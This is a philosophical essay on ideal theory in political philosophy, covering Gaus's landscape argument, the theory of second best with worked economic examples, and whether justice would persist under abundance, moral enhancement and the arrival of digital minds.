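The shape of the landscape depends on how institutions affect one another. If each reform always adds the same amount of justice, whatever other institutions exist, there is only one peak and every improvement leads towards it. Reformers can then reach the ideal without knowing where it is. At the other extreme, changing one institution might alter the effects of all the others so much that neighbouring worlds have completely unrelated scores. A world just like the ideal except for its tax rate could then be terrible, so getting close would be no achievement. Gaus argues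 that an ideal can be a useful guide only between these extremes, where there are several peaks but similarity still tells us something. (The economists' theorem of the second best also concerns interactions of this kind.)

Gaus thinks, though, that we can reliably judge how just a world would be only if it is in our "neighbourhood", meaning similar to ours. In less similar worlds, more institutions differ at once, and mistakes about how they interact accumulate.

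Suppose four worlds are arranged in a row. Ours scores 40, and its neighbours score 45 and 30. Reformers believe that the fourth world, just beyond the one that scores 30, would score 90. They have good evidence for the first three scores, but nobody has ever lived in a world like the fourth. The reformers can climb to 45 with some confidence, or go down to 30 in the hope of reaching 90. Gaus calls this dilemma "the Choice".

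The better option depends on how likely the reformers are to succeed. Let *p* be the probability that they reach the distant world and it really scores 90. Suppose that if they fail they are stuck at 30, and that they care only about the average score they can expect to end up with. They should then pursue the ideal if

90*p* + 30(1 − *p*) > 45,

which means that *p* must be greater than 25%. If they could return to 40 after failing, 10% would be enough. If they could return and then climb to 45, any chance of success would justify the attempt, as long as the years they lost did not matter.

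But the years in the valley matter to the people who live through them. Suppose we add up the scores over 50 years and the crossing takes 20. Staying at 45 gives a total of 2,250. Success gives 20 years at 30 and 30 years at 90, a total of 3,300, while being stuck at 30 gives 1,500. The chance of success now has to be about 42% for the attempt to match staying put. Even this calculation lets gains to later generations make up for losses to the generation in the valley, and Robeyns notes that whether they can is itself a question of justice.

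The Choice arises only when the ideal is beyond our neighbourhood, a better neighbour is in another direction, and similarity to the ideal still counts for something. If the ideal were in our neighbourhood, reformers might still have to cross a valley to reach it, but they could judge fairly well whether it was worth it. If the world that scores 45 were in the same direction as the ideal, they could make the improvement and get closer to the ideal at the same time. On a landscape with a single peak, the best local improvement never leads away from the ideal, and on a completely irregular one there is no reason to approach the ideal gradually.

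A reformer's estimate of 90 may also be too high if she reached it by making rough guesses about a hundred distant worlds and picking the one with the highest score, because she has probably overestimated that world. Gaus concludes that people committed to an ideal will often have to give up improvements they could be confident of to pursue a world they understand poorly, and this is the "tyranny" in his title.

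However, we do not always know more about societies that resemble our own. Citizens of a dictatorship can learn a great deal about Norway by reading about it or going there, even though their own society is very different. By contrast, a small change to a country's banking rules may have effects that nobody foresees. Gaus's warning applies most clearly to societies that have never existed. When a very different society does exist, reformers know more about what it is like than about how to bring it about.

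Gaus's own solution is an "Open Society", in which people with different ideals live under shared moral rules and can learn from one another's search for justice. Wiens objected in 2018 that this resembles the ideal theories Gaus wants to dismiss, and that Gaus neglects how it too might tyrannise people's efforts to make society more just. In a later paper, Wiens, K. Hankins and R. Muldoon argue that philosophers' usual methods are too speculative to show how large the trade-off is between pursuing an ideal and making steady improvements. They propose more structured thought experiments and have so far presented two basic versions. The percentages above illustrate the difficulty, since they change from 10% to 42% depending on what happens after a failure and how long the journey takes.

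### Wiens's case against guidance by ideals

Gaus worries that we cannot see distant ideals clearly. In *Against Ideal Guidance* (2015), Wiens argues that even a clear view would not help us choose principles for an unjust society. This argument is separate from his claim that ideals beyond the feasibility frontier make poor long-term goals.

In Cohen's model of justice and prosperity, the ideal is the best combination of the two values in a very large feasible set, and the best policy for today is the best combination in a much smaller one. We can find today's policy from the smaller set and the indifference curves, which express how much each value matters, without knowing the ideal. Knowing only the ideal is not enough, because many different sets of curves would give the same ideal but rank the options below it differently.

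Eva Erman and Niklas Möller criticised Wiens's argument in 2022, and Wiens conceded the next year that their objections were "largely correct". He now claims only that ideal theory is uninformative for certain practical purposes, and leaves open whether it is informative for others. This narrower claim is easier to accept. If a friend says that her ideal society would have no inherited wealth, we learn something about her values, but not how much prosperity she would give up for a small cut in inheritance.

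Wiens returned to the subject in the book *From the Best to the Rest* (2025). A 2024 draft, *The Best and the Rest*, distinguishes idealised models from principles. A principle states a condition, such as Rousseau's requirement that laws reflect a shared vision of the common good, while a model describes a particular set of institutions at work in particular circumstances. In one simple model, citizens vote on an annual tax of 0.5% on wealth above $1 million, and anyone who does not vote pays a $500 fine. The tax passes because 60% favour it. If 60% had opposed it, the same institutions would have produced no tax.

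Wiens thinks the fact that a principle describes an ideal society gives us no reason to accept it, because philosophers call a model ideal after comparing it with others, and the same reasoning would probably support a rival model with conflicting features. Cohen's camping trip and Brennan's village may be an example. Both are full of kind people who help one another, but the campers share their equipment while the villagers own farms and shops. If kindness and mutual help are what make a society attractive, neither picture gives us a reason to prefer its system of ownership.

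Wiens argues that anyone who wants to base principles on an ideal has to show that no rival is equally well supported, though he does not claim to have proved that this problem affects every ideal. He also does not reject principles just because they are idealistic. People might accept Rousseau's principle because following it would reduce injustice now, but that reason does not depend on Rousseau's picture of a perfect republic.

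He still thinks idealised models can explain what political terms mean. For example, it is hard to see how citizens whose interests conflict could have a "shared vision of the common good". In Rousseau's model, they set aside their private interests when they vote and judge each law impartially. This shows one way they could share such a vision, whether or not we want to live in that society.

Idealised models can also matter for empirical research. Suppose people are discussing whether democracy slows economic growth, and by "democracy" they mean that citizens govern themselves collectively. A political scientist cites studies in which a country counts as a democracy if it holds competitive elections. Her results may be correct and still not answer their question, because citizens can choose their leaders without having much influence over what the leaders do. An idealised model of self-government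 would help them and the political scientist notice that they are using the word differently.

Philosophers can also use models to study trade-offs, by comparing how much freedom or equality different institutions provide in various circumstances. Wiens and Sean Ingham identify three common mistakes in these comparisons: describing one of the options too vaguely, changing the circumstances from one option to the next, and assuming circumstances that don't suit the purpose of the comparison. Brennan complained that Cohen had made the second mistake in the camping trip argument.

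### Measuring how far we fall short

If Sen is right, people can rank two societies without a benchmark. Moving the benchmark does not change the ranking either. If the best possible society scores 90, societies that score 40 and 45 achieve 44% and 50% of what is possible. If the best scores 450, they achieve 9% and 10%. The second society is better by 5 points in both cases.

The score of a distant world can affect what reformers should do if they might reach it. If the world beyond the valley scored 450 rather than 90, a chance of about 4% would be enough to justify the risk of getting stuck at 30. The score matters here because they might reach that world, not because it is the highest score possible, so an even better world that they had no chance of reaching would not affect their decision.

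A benchmark is more useful for judging how well people have used their opportunities. Suppose a poor country scores 45 for justice and could have reached 50, while a rich country scores 60 and could have reached 100. The rich country is more just, but it has achieved a smaller share of what it could have. To make this second comparison, we need to know the best that each country could have done, but not what a perfectly just society would be like.

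Robeyns suggests another use for an ideal. Many people in countries with equal legal rights believe that men and women are already treated justly. She argues that to assess this claim, we need to know what full justice between the sexes would require. We would need to know that to confirm the claim, but we could refute it by identifying just one possible arrangement that would be more just, such as one in which having children did not damage women's careers more than men's. A standard of full justice would still help people search for such arrangements and explain why they are improvements.

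To give a meaningful percentage, a benchmark also needs a fairly good estimate of the top score. Researchers had one when they compared their cash transfers with a perfectly targeted scheme, because they could calculate what perfect targeting would cost. For a whole society, the estimate is likely to be poor because, as Gaus argues, the best possible society may be very different from any that people have known. If the best possible society could score anything from 60 to 200, a society that scores 40 has achieved between 20% and 67% of what is possible. Its citizens can still be confident that a neighbouring society that scores 45 is more just.

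## Can moving closer to an ideal make things worse?

Moving closer to an ideal can make things worse, because one feature of the ideal may do harm without another, and a reformer may bring about only the first. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if a society cannot meet one condition for the best possible outcome, meeting the other conditions is in general no longer best. Economists call the best outcome still available the "second best". The result is a good reason to doubt that a reform must help because it makes a society more like the ideal, but it does not show that such reforms usually fail.

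### A monopoly that pollutes

Suppose one firm makes all the cement in a region. If it charges £P a tonne, buyers take Q tonnes a day, where P = 100 − Q. Each tonne costs the firm £20 to make and does £30 of damage to the neighbours' health, which the firm does not pay for. In a textbook ideal economy, firms would compete and polluters would pay for the harm they do.

Buyers value Q tonnes at 100Q − Q²/2 altogether, and the full cost of Q tonnes, including the damage, is 50Q. The difference is the social surplus:

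50Q − Q²/2.

The surplus is highest, at £1,250 a day, when the firm makes 50 tonnes. The monopolist makes the most profit by selling only 40 tonnes at £60 each, which reduces the surplus to £1,200. The monopoly price harms buyers, but it limits pollution almost as well as a tax would.

If the government breaks up the firm and does nothing else, competition drives the price down to £20 and output up to 80 tonnes. Buyers gain £2,400 a day, the firm's owners lose £1,600, and the neighbours suffer another £1,200 of damage, so the surplus falls by £400. If the government instead leaves the monopoly in place and taxes each tonne at £30, the firm cuts its output to 25 tonnes, and the surplus also falls.

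| | Price | Tonnes a day | Surplus a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no pollution tax | £60 | 40 | £1,200 |
| Competition, no pollution tax | £20 | 80 | £800 |
| Monopoly, pollution tax | £75 | 25 | £937.50 |
| Competition, pollution tax | £50 | 50 | £1,250 |

Removing either fault alone makes things worse, and removing both makes them slightly better. If the monopoly has to stay, the policy with the highest surplus is to pay the firm a subsidy of £20 a tonne, which would lead it to make 50 tonnes. Nobody would arrive at a subsidy for a polluting monopolist by copying as much of the ideal as possible. (The surplus counts a pound for the firm's owners the same as a pound for a sick neighbour, so someone who cares about fairness might still reject the subsidy.)

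WRI's *Pollution Taxes in a Second-Best World* (2003) similarly warns that economists who study environmental policy in isolation often have to change their advice significantly when an economy already has other distortions.

### Lipsey and Lancaster's proof

The cement market has one product and two faulty institutions. Lipsey and Lancaster's proof, in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1973; first published 1956), covers any number of products and shows how a fault in one market can change what is best in all the others. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets out the proof step by step.

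Let x₁ to xₙ be the amounts of n goods. The function F gives the overall value of any combination of these amounts, and the equation G = 0 describes the combinations that use up exactly the resources available. The problem is to make F as large as possible while keeping G = 0. Write Fᵢ for the value that a little more of good i would add, and Gᵢ for the resources it would use. At the best combination, for every good,

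Fᵢ = λGᵢ,

where λ is the value that slightly more resources would add. If this failed, so that the last hour of labour added more value in a bakery than in a shoe factory, people could do better by moving some labour to the bakery. Dividing the equation for good i by the one for good n gives the ideal conditions:

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ.

The rate at which people are willing to trade one good for another equals the rate at which the economy can turn one into the other.

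Now suppose something prevents the economy from meeting this condition for good 1. For example, a monopolist might keep the price of good 1 at twice what it costs to make. Then F₁/Fₙ = kG₁/Gₙ, with k = 2. This is an extra constraint, which we can write as H = 0, where H = F₁/Fₙ − kG₁/Gₙ. The best combination that respects both constraints satisfies

Fᵢ = βGᵢ + μHᵢ.

Here β does the job that λ did before. Hᵢ measures how much a little more of good i would push against the extra constraint, and μ measures how much that matters. Dividing as before gives

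Fᵢ/Fₙ = (βGᵢ + μHᵢ)/(βGₙ + μHₙ),

which usually differs from Gᵢ/Gₙ. The fault in the market for good 1 has added a term to the condition for every other good. It can now be worth making the "wrong" amount of good i because of how this affects good 1.

Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, gives a trade example that shows what the extra term means in practice. A small country makes one product and imports two others. Say it makes bread and imports sugar, which has a 10% tariff that nobody can remove. The tariff leads people to eat too little sugar and too much bread. The best tariff on the other import depends on what that import is, even though under ideal conditions there would be no tariffs at all. If it is butter, which people eat with bread, the best tariff is more than 10%, because more expensive butter reduces the demand for bread.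 If it is tea, which people drink with sugar, the government should subsidise it. If it is dates, which people eat instead of either bread or sugar, the best tariff is between zero and 10%.

Lipsey noticed that economists kept discovering the same result in different contexts without seeing that it was general, and Lancaster proved it. Their paper states the result in two ways. The first is that when one condition for the optimum can't be met, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". The second is that people can reach the second best only by departing from all the other conditions. Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, points out that the second version claims more than they proved. The proof shows only that meeting the remaining conditions is not necessarily best, though sometimes it still is.

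### From markets to political ideals

The political theorist Robert Goodin brought the result into political philosophy in *Political Ideals and Political Practice* (1995). In an example that Wiens quotes, your ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the dealer has none. You could have a new silver Ford, which matches the ideal in two respects out of three, or a year-old black Mercedes, which matches it in none. You may well prefer the Mercedes. Goodin thought political ideals could be like this. We would like liberty, equality, fraternity and prosperity, but perhaps the first three are possible together only in a poor society. If so, we can't assume that the best available society is the one that realises the most of these ideals.

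Estlund calls the general mistake the "fallacy of approximation". When several things are desirable as a package and one is missing, he writes, "the value of the rest of them is thrown back into question". Professor Procrastinate would commit this fallacy if he agreed to write the review on the grounds that agreeing is half of what he ought to do.

Geoffrey Brennan, an economist who also wrote philosophy, treated ethics as an optimisation problem in which people should choose the best option feasible for them. On this view, they need to know what is feasible as well as what is valuable. In 2005, he and Pettit used the theory of second best to argue that the best institutions for real conditions may look very different from ideal ones. The limit on what people can do plays the same role here as G in the proof. It helps determine the answer from the start, so a planner cannot first find the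 ideal and then adjust it to what is feasible.

Goodin thought the theorem affected only institutions and policies, which he called "surface attributes", and not basic values. A supporter of Rawls can easily accept this and say that a government should never copy the institutions of a perfectly just society into an unjust one, but should choose whichever available institutions best satisfy Rawls's principles.

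Wiens argues that the theorem can apply to principles too. The variables in the proof need not be amounts of goods, and could instead measure freedom, equality and security, provided that a society cannot have as much as it likes of all three. The ideal society would then have a certain balance between each pair of values. If a society cannot achieve the ideal balance between freedom and security, it should not necessarily aim for the ideal balance between freedom and equality, even if it can achieve that one.

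His numerical example does not quite show this. He scores freedom (f), equality (e) and security (s) from 0 to 1, multiplies the scores to get a society's overall value, and assumes that f + e²s² = 1. The ideal balance requires both f/s = 2se² and f/e = 2es². But both equations reduce to f = 2e²s², so a society that fails to satisfy one cannot satisfy the other.

A simpler case does show it. Suppose a society has nine points to divide among the three values, and we again multiply the scores. The best division is three points each, for a product of 27. Now suppose the society always ends up with twice as much freedom as security for some political reason.

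| | Freedom | Equality | Security | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Freedom must be twice security: best division | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Freedom must be twice security, and reformers keep equality level with freedom | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 23.3 |
| Equality cannot exceed 2: best division | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 24.5 |

In the ideal society, people have as much equality as freedom. Reformers who insist on keeping this part of the ideal reduce the value from 24 to 23.3.

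The last row shows a limit to the theorem, one that Wiens also emphasises. If the obstacle is a cap on the amount of one value, rather than on the balance between two, the others should keep their ideal balance, as freedom and security do here by remaining equal. Wiens says the same about a change in costs. If security becomes more expensive, the society should have less of it, as expected. Wiens thinks it is a serious misunderstanding to suggest, as philosophers often do, that any departure from ideal conditions makes the rest of the ideal suspect.

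*Assessing Ideal Theories* corrects a related mistake by Goodin and others, who apply the theorem whenever an assumption behind an ideal is false. The conditions in the theorem's proof correspond to the principles an ideal theory arrives at, not to its assumptions, so the theorem applies when a society fails to satisfy one of those principles. For example, if a society fails to guarantee equal basic liberties, as one of Rawls's principles requires, it is an open question whether it should follow his difference principle. Rawls also assumes that people have a sense of justice, and many people may lack one, but this matters only if it leads the society to fail to satisfy one of his principles. Critics who want to use the theorem against an ideal therefore need evidence that people will fail to satisfy at least one of its principles.

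Even then, Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem removes only one argument for following the difference principle, that doing so would bring society closer to Rawls's ideal. A reformer could still follow the principle because they think the worst off should have as much as possible, whatever else is wrong with their society.

### When partial progress is safe

Partial progress is safest when the parts of an ideal are separable, meaning that the value of improving one does not depend on the others. If goods 1 and n do not affect the value or cost of the other goods, and the other goods do not affect theirs, then Hᵢ is zero for all the other goods. The ideal conditions still hold among those goods, so a government can apply them while ignoring the monopoly.

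Lipsey says he knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases in real economies where moving closer to an ideal made things worse. In politics, the value of some reforms, but not all, depends on other conditions. Holding elections may be worth much less where the government controls the newspapers, but stopping the police from torturing suspects is an improvement whether or not the tax system is fair.

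The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that separability is more common among basic goods. In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, he argues that if things such as happiness and knowledge are good in themselves, their values may simply add up. If more of each is also always better than less, he thinks the best state we can achieve is plausibly the one closest to the ideal.

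The cement market supports part of this. Its value is not separable when we describe the market by its institutions, since competition adds £312.50 a day to the surplus if there is a pollution tax and reduces it by £400 a day if there is not. It is separable when we describe the market by what people ultimately care about, because we just add the buyers' gains to the firm's profits and subtract the damage. Reducing the damage by £100 is worth the same whatever happens to the other two. But a reform seldom changes just one basic good, and breaking up the monopoly changes all three. "Closest" also has to mean closest in value, so that an important good counts for more than a trivial one. Getting as close as we can then means little more than doing as much good as we can, and we still have to work out which reform would do that.

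Getting closer to the ideal amount of something is also not always an improvement. Schwarz imagines a feature whose ideal level is 7 but which we cannot raise above 6. The best level we can reach might then be 2. For example, if a stream is seven metres wide and a village has only six metres of planks, the village is better off with a short fishing jetty than with a bridge that stops a metre from the far bank.

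Schwarz adds that the theorem is about ratios, and that the best achievable state may keep some of the ideal amounts. In the table above, equality stays at 3 when freedom has to be twice security. The theorem also does not establish how much harm approximation does. Keeping equality level with freedom lowers the society's value by about 3%, whereas breaking up the cement monopoly reduces the surplus by a third.

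An economist who knows only that a market has two faults cannot say whether removing one of them would help. If each tonne of cement did £10 of damage instead of £30, the surplus would be £2,000 a day under monopoly and £2,400 under competition, so the government would be right to break up the firm even without a pollution tax. Breaking it up would reduce the surplus only if the damage exceeded £20 a tonne.

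### Should reformers follow the ideal when they know little?

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that ignorance is a reason to stick to the ideal rule. Suppose the ideal tax on some good is zero, and we know that a fault elsewhere has moved the best tax to either plus 10% or minus 10%, but we have no idea which. If the harm rises with the square of the error, leaving the tax at zero does 100 units of harm either way. A 10% tax does no harm if we guessed right and 400 units if we guessed wrong, which is 200 on average, so we should keep the tax at zero.

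Lipsey replies that harm need not grow this way. He worked through a standard model of tariffs in which, beyond a certain point, each further increase did less additional harm than the one before. If an error of 10 points does 100 units of harm but an error of 20 does only 150, then guessing does 75 units of harm on average, while staying at zero does 100. Ng's argument is therefore sound for small errors in many ordinary cases, but it does not justify copying the ideal one piece at a time in general.

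Critics have complained that the theory of second best has no practical use. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* describes it as suited to blackboard demonstrations and unable to advance the analysis of public issues. Lipsey himself thinks that governments cannot calculate the second-best policy for a whole economy, since no model includes all the faults of real markets. He recommends judging particular reforms in particular places, rather than doing nothing or treating every intervention as equally good. In his example, advisers tell a poor country to end its "distorting" sugar subsidies. If the United States still subsidises its own sugar, American imports may destroy the local industry and leave its workers unemployed.

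### What to find out before copying part of an ideal

Before copying one part of an ideal, a reformer should ask whether it depends on other parts that will still be missing. Denmark, for instance, makes it fairly easy for firms to dismiss workers, but it also pays generous unemployment benefits and helps people to retrain. A government that copied only the easy dismissals might leave its workers less secure without making them any more employable.

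She also needs some idea of how large the effects are. In the cement market, this means estimating how much more cement people would buy at a lower price and how much damage each tonne does. She doesn't need to know that the ideal output is 50 tonnes. The ideal may still help by reminding her that competition works well only if polluters pay, which could lead her to look for the damage.

If two reforms depend on each other, a government may be able to make them together. The economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz found that cutting all distorting taxes by the same proportion will generally raise welfare. Lipsey objects that real economies have many kinds of fault besides taxes, and nobody knows how to measure an equal reduction in a monopoly, a tariff and a lack of information. For two or three closely connected faults, though, a government can often work out a package of reforms.

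Timing matters too. Suppose the pollution tax would take two years to pass. If the government breaks up the cement monopoly now, people lose £400 a day until the tax arrives and gain £50 a day afterwards, compared with leaving the monopoly alone. The gains would take 16 years to make up for the losses, so the government would do better to wait and make both changes together. But if the monopolist would use its profits to stop the tax from ever passing, breaking up the firm first might be worth the loss.

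## Would justice still matter with abundance and engineered altruism?

The philosopher David Hume argued that justice exists only because goods are scarce and people's generosity is limited. If he was right, a society that was rich and kind enough would not need it. Technology might one day relax both limits, by making most goods cheap and letting people choose the motives of humans or machines. Justice would probably still matter in such a world, because some things would stay scarce and even kind people would disagree about what to do with them. But it would be much harder to defend a modest standard of justice by saying that nobody can change human nature.

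### Hume's four extreme cases

Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property* in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), divides the goods people enjoy into three kinds: the satisfactions of the mind, which nobody can take away; the body, which an attacker can injure without gaining any use of it; and possessions, which can pass to someone else undamaged and are too few to satisfy everyone. People also care most about themselves, less about their relations and friends, and least about strangers. Hume thought this partiality would do little harm if possessions were not so scarce and so easy to take. Since they are, people need a convention of leaving one another's possessions alone. This convention need not begin with a promise, just as two men can row a boat together without promising to, because each expects the other to keep pulling.

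In *Of Justice*, part of his second *Enquiry* (1751), Hume tests this explanation on four extreme cases. In the first, nature gives everyone more than they could want, without work. If someone takes my apple, I can just reach for another, so there is no point in dividing the apples into mine and yours. In the second, goods are as scarce as they are now, but everyone cares about everyone else as much as about himself. Nobody would need boundary stones between fields, or a contract before relying on a neighbour's help. Hume thought that close families came near to this. He says that religious enthusiasts sometimes tried to share all their property, but went back to separate ownership because their selfishness returned or had only been hidden.

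In Hume's third case, a society has so little that most people will die however hard they work and save. After a shipwreck, he says, a survivor may grab whatever will save him, no matter who owns it. In the fourth, a virtuous man falls among violent ruffians, beyond the protection of the law. He may arm himself with the first sword he can seize, since respect for property would no longer protect him or anyone else.

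Hume concludes from these cases that "by rendering justice totally useless, you thereby totally destroy its essence", but they mostly show that people can sometimes do without rules of property. A country with unlimited food could still imprison people without trial or deny some of them a vote. Hume's everyday examples of abundance were air and water, which he thought nobody could use unjustly, but factories have since polluted both and harmed other people. He also asks whether anyone would blame starving people for taking bread by force and dividing it equally. If dividing it equally is better than leaving it to the strongest, fairness still matters after the rules of property have lapsed.

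### Rawls's version

Rawls calls these background conditions the "circumstances of justice" and says he adds nothing essential to Hume's account. Some concern people's situation. Many people live in the same territory, nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest, and goods are moderately scarce, so people gain by cooperating but cannot produce as much as they all want. The others concern the people themselves, who have different plans of life and make conflicting claims on what is available. Their knowledge and judgement are also limited, which leads them to different religious and political views.

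Disputes about justice can arise even among unselfish people. Rawls notes that the ideals of saints and heroes can be "as irreconcilably opposed as any other interests". Such disputes would disappear only among saints who all worked for a single, clearly defined end. Without the circumstances of justice, he says, there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be no occasion for physical courage if nothing threatened life or limb.

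### Does justice disappear when nobody needs it?

The comparison with courage is ambiguous. A soldier may still be brave in peacetime, when nobody needs that courage. Similarly, a society might not need to enforce justice because it is already just.

Karl Marx is often read as agreeing with Hume on this point. His *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875) describes an early stage of communism in which people receive goods in proportion to their work. In the higher stage, production is abundant and people want to work for its own sake. Society can then leave behind the "narrow horizon of bourgeois right", and people contribute according to their abilities and receive according to their needs. Readers disagree about whether this describes a just society or one that no longer needs justice. Cohen thought Marx relied on abundance because Marx expected people to fight over goods if they were scarce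 at all. Cohen doubted that abundance would come, and hoped that people could learn to share moderately scarce goods willingly.

Rawls called justice the first virtue of social institutions, but he also compared it to courage. The American philosopher Michael Sandel used this comparison against him in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), arguing that if justice resembles courage, it is a remedy for a bad situation, and a society might do better not to need it. He imagines a family whose members share things out of affection and rarely think about what each is due. If they fall out and start insisting on fair shares, the family may become more just without becoming better.

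Sandel is right that affection can be worth more than an exact division of the washing-up. But an affectionate family may be unjust without noticing. If the daughter does all the housework and loves her brothers too much to complain, she is still doing more than her share.

Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, separates three questions that Hume's argument conflates: when people need rules of justice, when such rules will arise, and when a standard of justice applies. Suppose a village's only well has enough water for each household to draw on alternate days. At first the council fines anyone who draws on the wrong day. Later it drops the fines, and households keep to their days because they expect the others to. Their grandchildren keep to them out of conviction, and would even if a neighbour did not. Estlund calls these three arrangements a rule, a convention and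 a set of moral motives. The same standard of justice applies to all three, and it would be strange to say that it stopped applying once the villagers became just. He thinks that the last stages of communism, as Marx imagined them, might be beyond the state but not beyond justice.

On his view, justice applies when people who have to find a way forward together have conflicting interests or opinions. Either kind of conflict is enough, so justice applies even when two people both want a bridge over a river but disagree about how to build it. Accepting a fair decision does not remove the conflict. Two friends who toss a coin to choose a restaurant may both accept the result but still prefer different places. These conflicts can arise without anyone having a moral fault, as in Estlund's case of two families who need the same medicine.

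Estlund accepts that justice does not apply where there is no conflict of either kind. He concludes that we cannot use a standard of justice to condemn the conflicts that make it applicable, because it does not apply to a world without them. Removing all conflict might therefore make life much better without making it more just. How much this matters depends on whether abundance and kindness would remove the conflicts.

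### What stays scarce when goods are cheap

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which machines can do almost all human work. Food, medicine and housing might then cost next to nothing, but machines could not make more of everything. A thousand singers cannot all be among the ten most famous, and listeners would still have only 24 hours a day, however many songs computers wrote. If two cousins both want the lakeside house where their grandmother was born, making each of them a thousand times richer will only raise the price. Only one party at a time can hold a majority of the seats in parliament, however rich the country becomes.

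Technology could ease some of these conflicts. One cousin might be happy with a perfect copy of the house. Political power is harder to replace, because the people who hold it can decide who gets everything else, including the cheap goods.

Matter and energy would also run short eventually if demand kept growing. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Sun gives out roughly 20 trillion times as much. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would reach the Sun's whole output in about 1,500 years. People could then settle around other stars, but if they spread out in every direction at a constant speed, the volume of space they had reached would grow only with the cube of time. Between years 10,000 and 20,000, that volume would become eight times larger, while a population growing by 1% a year would multiply by about 10⁴³. Lasting abundance therefore depends on limits to population growth,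 as Bostrom also points out. Someone would have to decide who may have children or make copies of themselves, and people could complain that the decision was unjust.

The first claims to resources in space may also be hard to reverse. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that advanced AI could bring these resources within reach much sooner than most people expect, and that whoever takes them first might gain a lasting advantage. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body. It does not clearly settle who owns what companies extract there, but American law has let companies keep it since 2015.

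Suppose ten billion people could divide 100 billion stars. Equal shares would give them ten each. If one company took 99%, everyone else could still have a tenth of a star each, and a tenth of the Sun's output is almost two trillion times the power humanity uses today. Someone who thinks justice requires only that everyone have enough may not object, as long as the company cannot use its wealth to rule the others, but anyone who thinks unearned inequality is unfair will object to this division as much as to any on Earth.

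How much is enough also depends on what people want. A person who wants a comfortable life could not use up the resources of one star. But one altruist may want to surround every star with as many happy people as it can support, while another wants to leave most of the galaxy untouched. Like Rawls's saints with opposed ideals, they are unselfish but cannot both have everything they want, and more stars would not end their disagreement.

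### Making people kinder

Engineered altruism would bring about something like Hume's second case. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that humanity may need it to survive. People evolved in small groups, so they care about those close to them and feel little for large numbers of strangers or for distant generations. This did limited damage when nobody could kill more than a few others. Modern weapons could let a small group kill millions, and billions of people who each do a little harm can change the climate. Voters share these limitations, so democratic governments may not correct them. Persson and Savulescu conclude that scientists should look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which they call moral enhancement, to supplement moral education.

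The evidence that drugs could make people more altruistic is weak. In 2011 the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues reported that the hormone oxytocin, which some had hoped would make people kinder, led Dutch men to favour their own group. Other researchers have struggled to replicate many findings about oxytocin. In 2010 Molly Crockett and her colleagues reported that volunteers who took the antidepressant citalopram became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in a game where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. A drug that makes people gentler may therefore also make them more willing to tolerate injustice.

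The philosopher John Harris objected in 2011 that moral enhancement could take away the "freedom to fall". He argued that there is no virtue in doing right if people are unable to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu answer that a woman who is kind by nature is no less free than a man who is tempted to be cruel, so making him more like her need not make him less free. They also imagine a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind whenever he is about to commit a terrible crime. They admit this would restrict freedom, but suggest that preventing murder might be worth it.

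The first reply works well for someone who chooses to take a drug and can stop when she likes. The God Machine is harder to defend because nobody could argue with it or vote to turn it off if it classified their protest as a terrible crime.

Even a perfectly safe drug would not remove every conflict. However kind they were, Estlund's bridge-builders would still have to work out which design will stand up, and a planner would still have to work out how many boots to make, which was Cohen's main worry about extending the camping trip to a whole society. People who cared equally about everyone could still disagree about what is good for them, as the two altruists do about the stars.

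### Minds designed to want what we want

Designers might have far more control over the motives of digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers, than over those of humans. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that many of our moral intuitions and practices rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for such beings. Some might be "super-beneficiaries", which *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes as much better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Digital minds could also come to far outnumber humans, because people could create them much faster.

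If digital minds are possible, they could bring scarcity back. Suppose £50 a day gives one person a good life, and the same money could run 1,000 digital minds whose lives are each just as good. A government that wanted only to maximise well-being would spend each extra £50 on digital minds. Resources abundant for ten billion people might then be scarce for ten trillion minds. If each mind also had a vote, whoever could afford to run the most copies of a mind might win every election.

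The minds might instead be too weak to claim anything. Hume considered rational creatures who lived among us but could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would place no limits on us and they could own nothing. Rawls's condition that nobody can dominate the rest has a similar implication if justice applies only when all his circumstances of justice hold. That implication is a strong reason not to read the circumstances that way. The creatures' weakness explains why their masters would be unlikely to adopt fair rules, but it does not show that the masters owe them nothing. Estlund argues more generally that even if only mutually beneficial rules would ever emerge, justice might still require other rules.

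Designers could also try to prevent conflict by creating minds that want only to serve. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, imagines AI servants that are about as intelligent as humans and matter morally. They enjoy serving, are free to leave, never do anything wrong, and have no desires unrelated to their service. A master's wishes would never conflict with his servant's, so on Hume's view the two would have no use for justice. Bales argues that creating such servants would still be wrong, other things being equal, because it would impair their autonomy, by which he means their ability to govern themselves.

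Bales's first reason is that a servant wants things only because humans want them. It vacuums because a human wants a clean room, and drives because a human wants to be somewhere else. Bales compares this with a wife, imagined by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who always buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he likes. Hill thought she lacked self-respect. The servant has even less of an independent life, since it wants nothing for its own sake.

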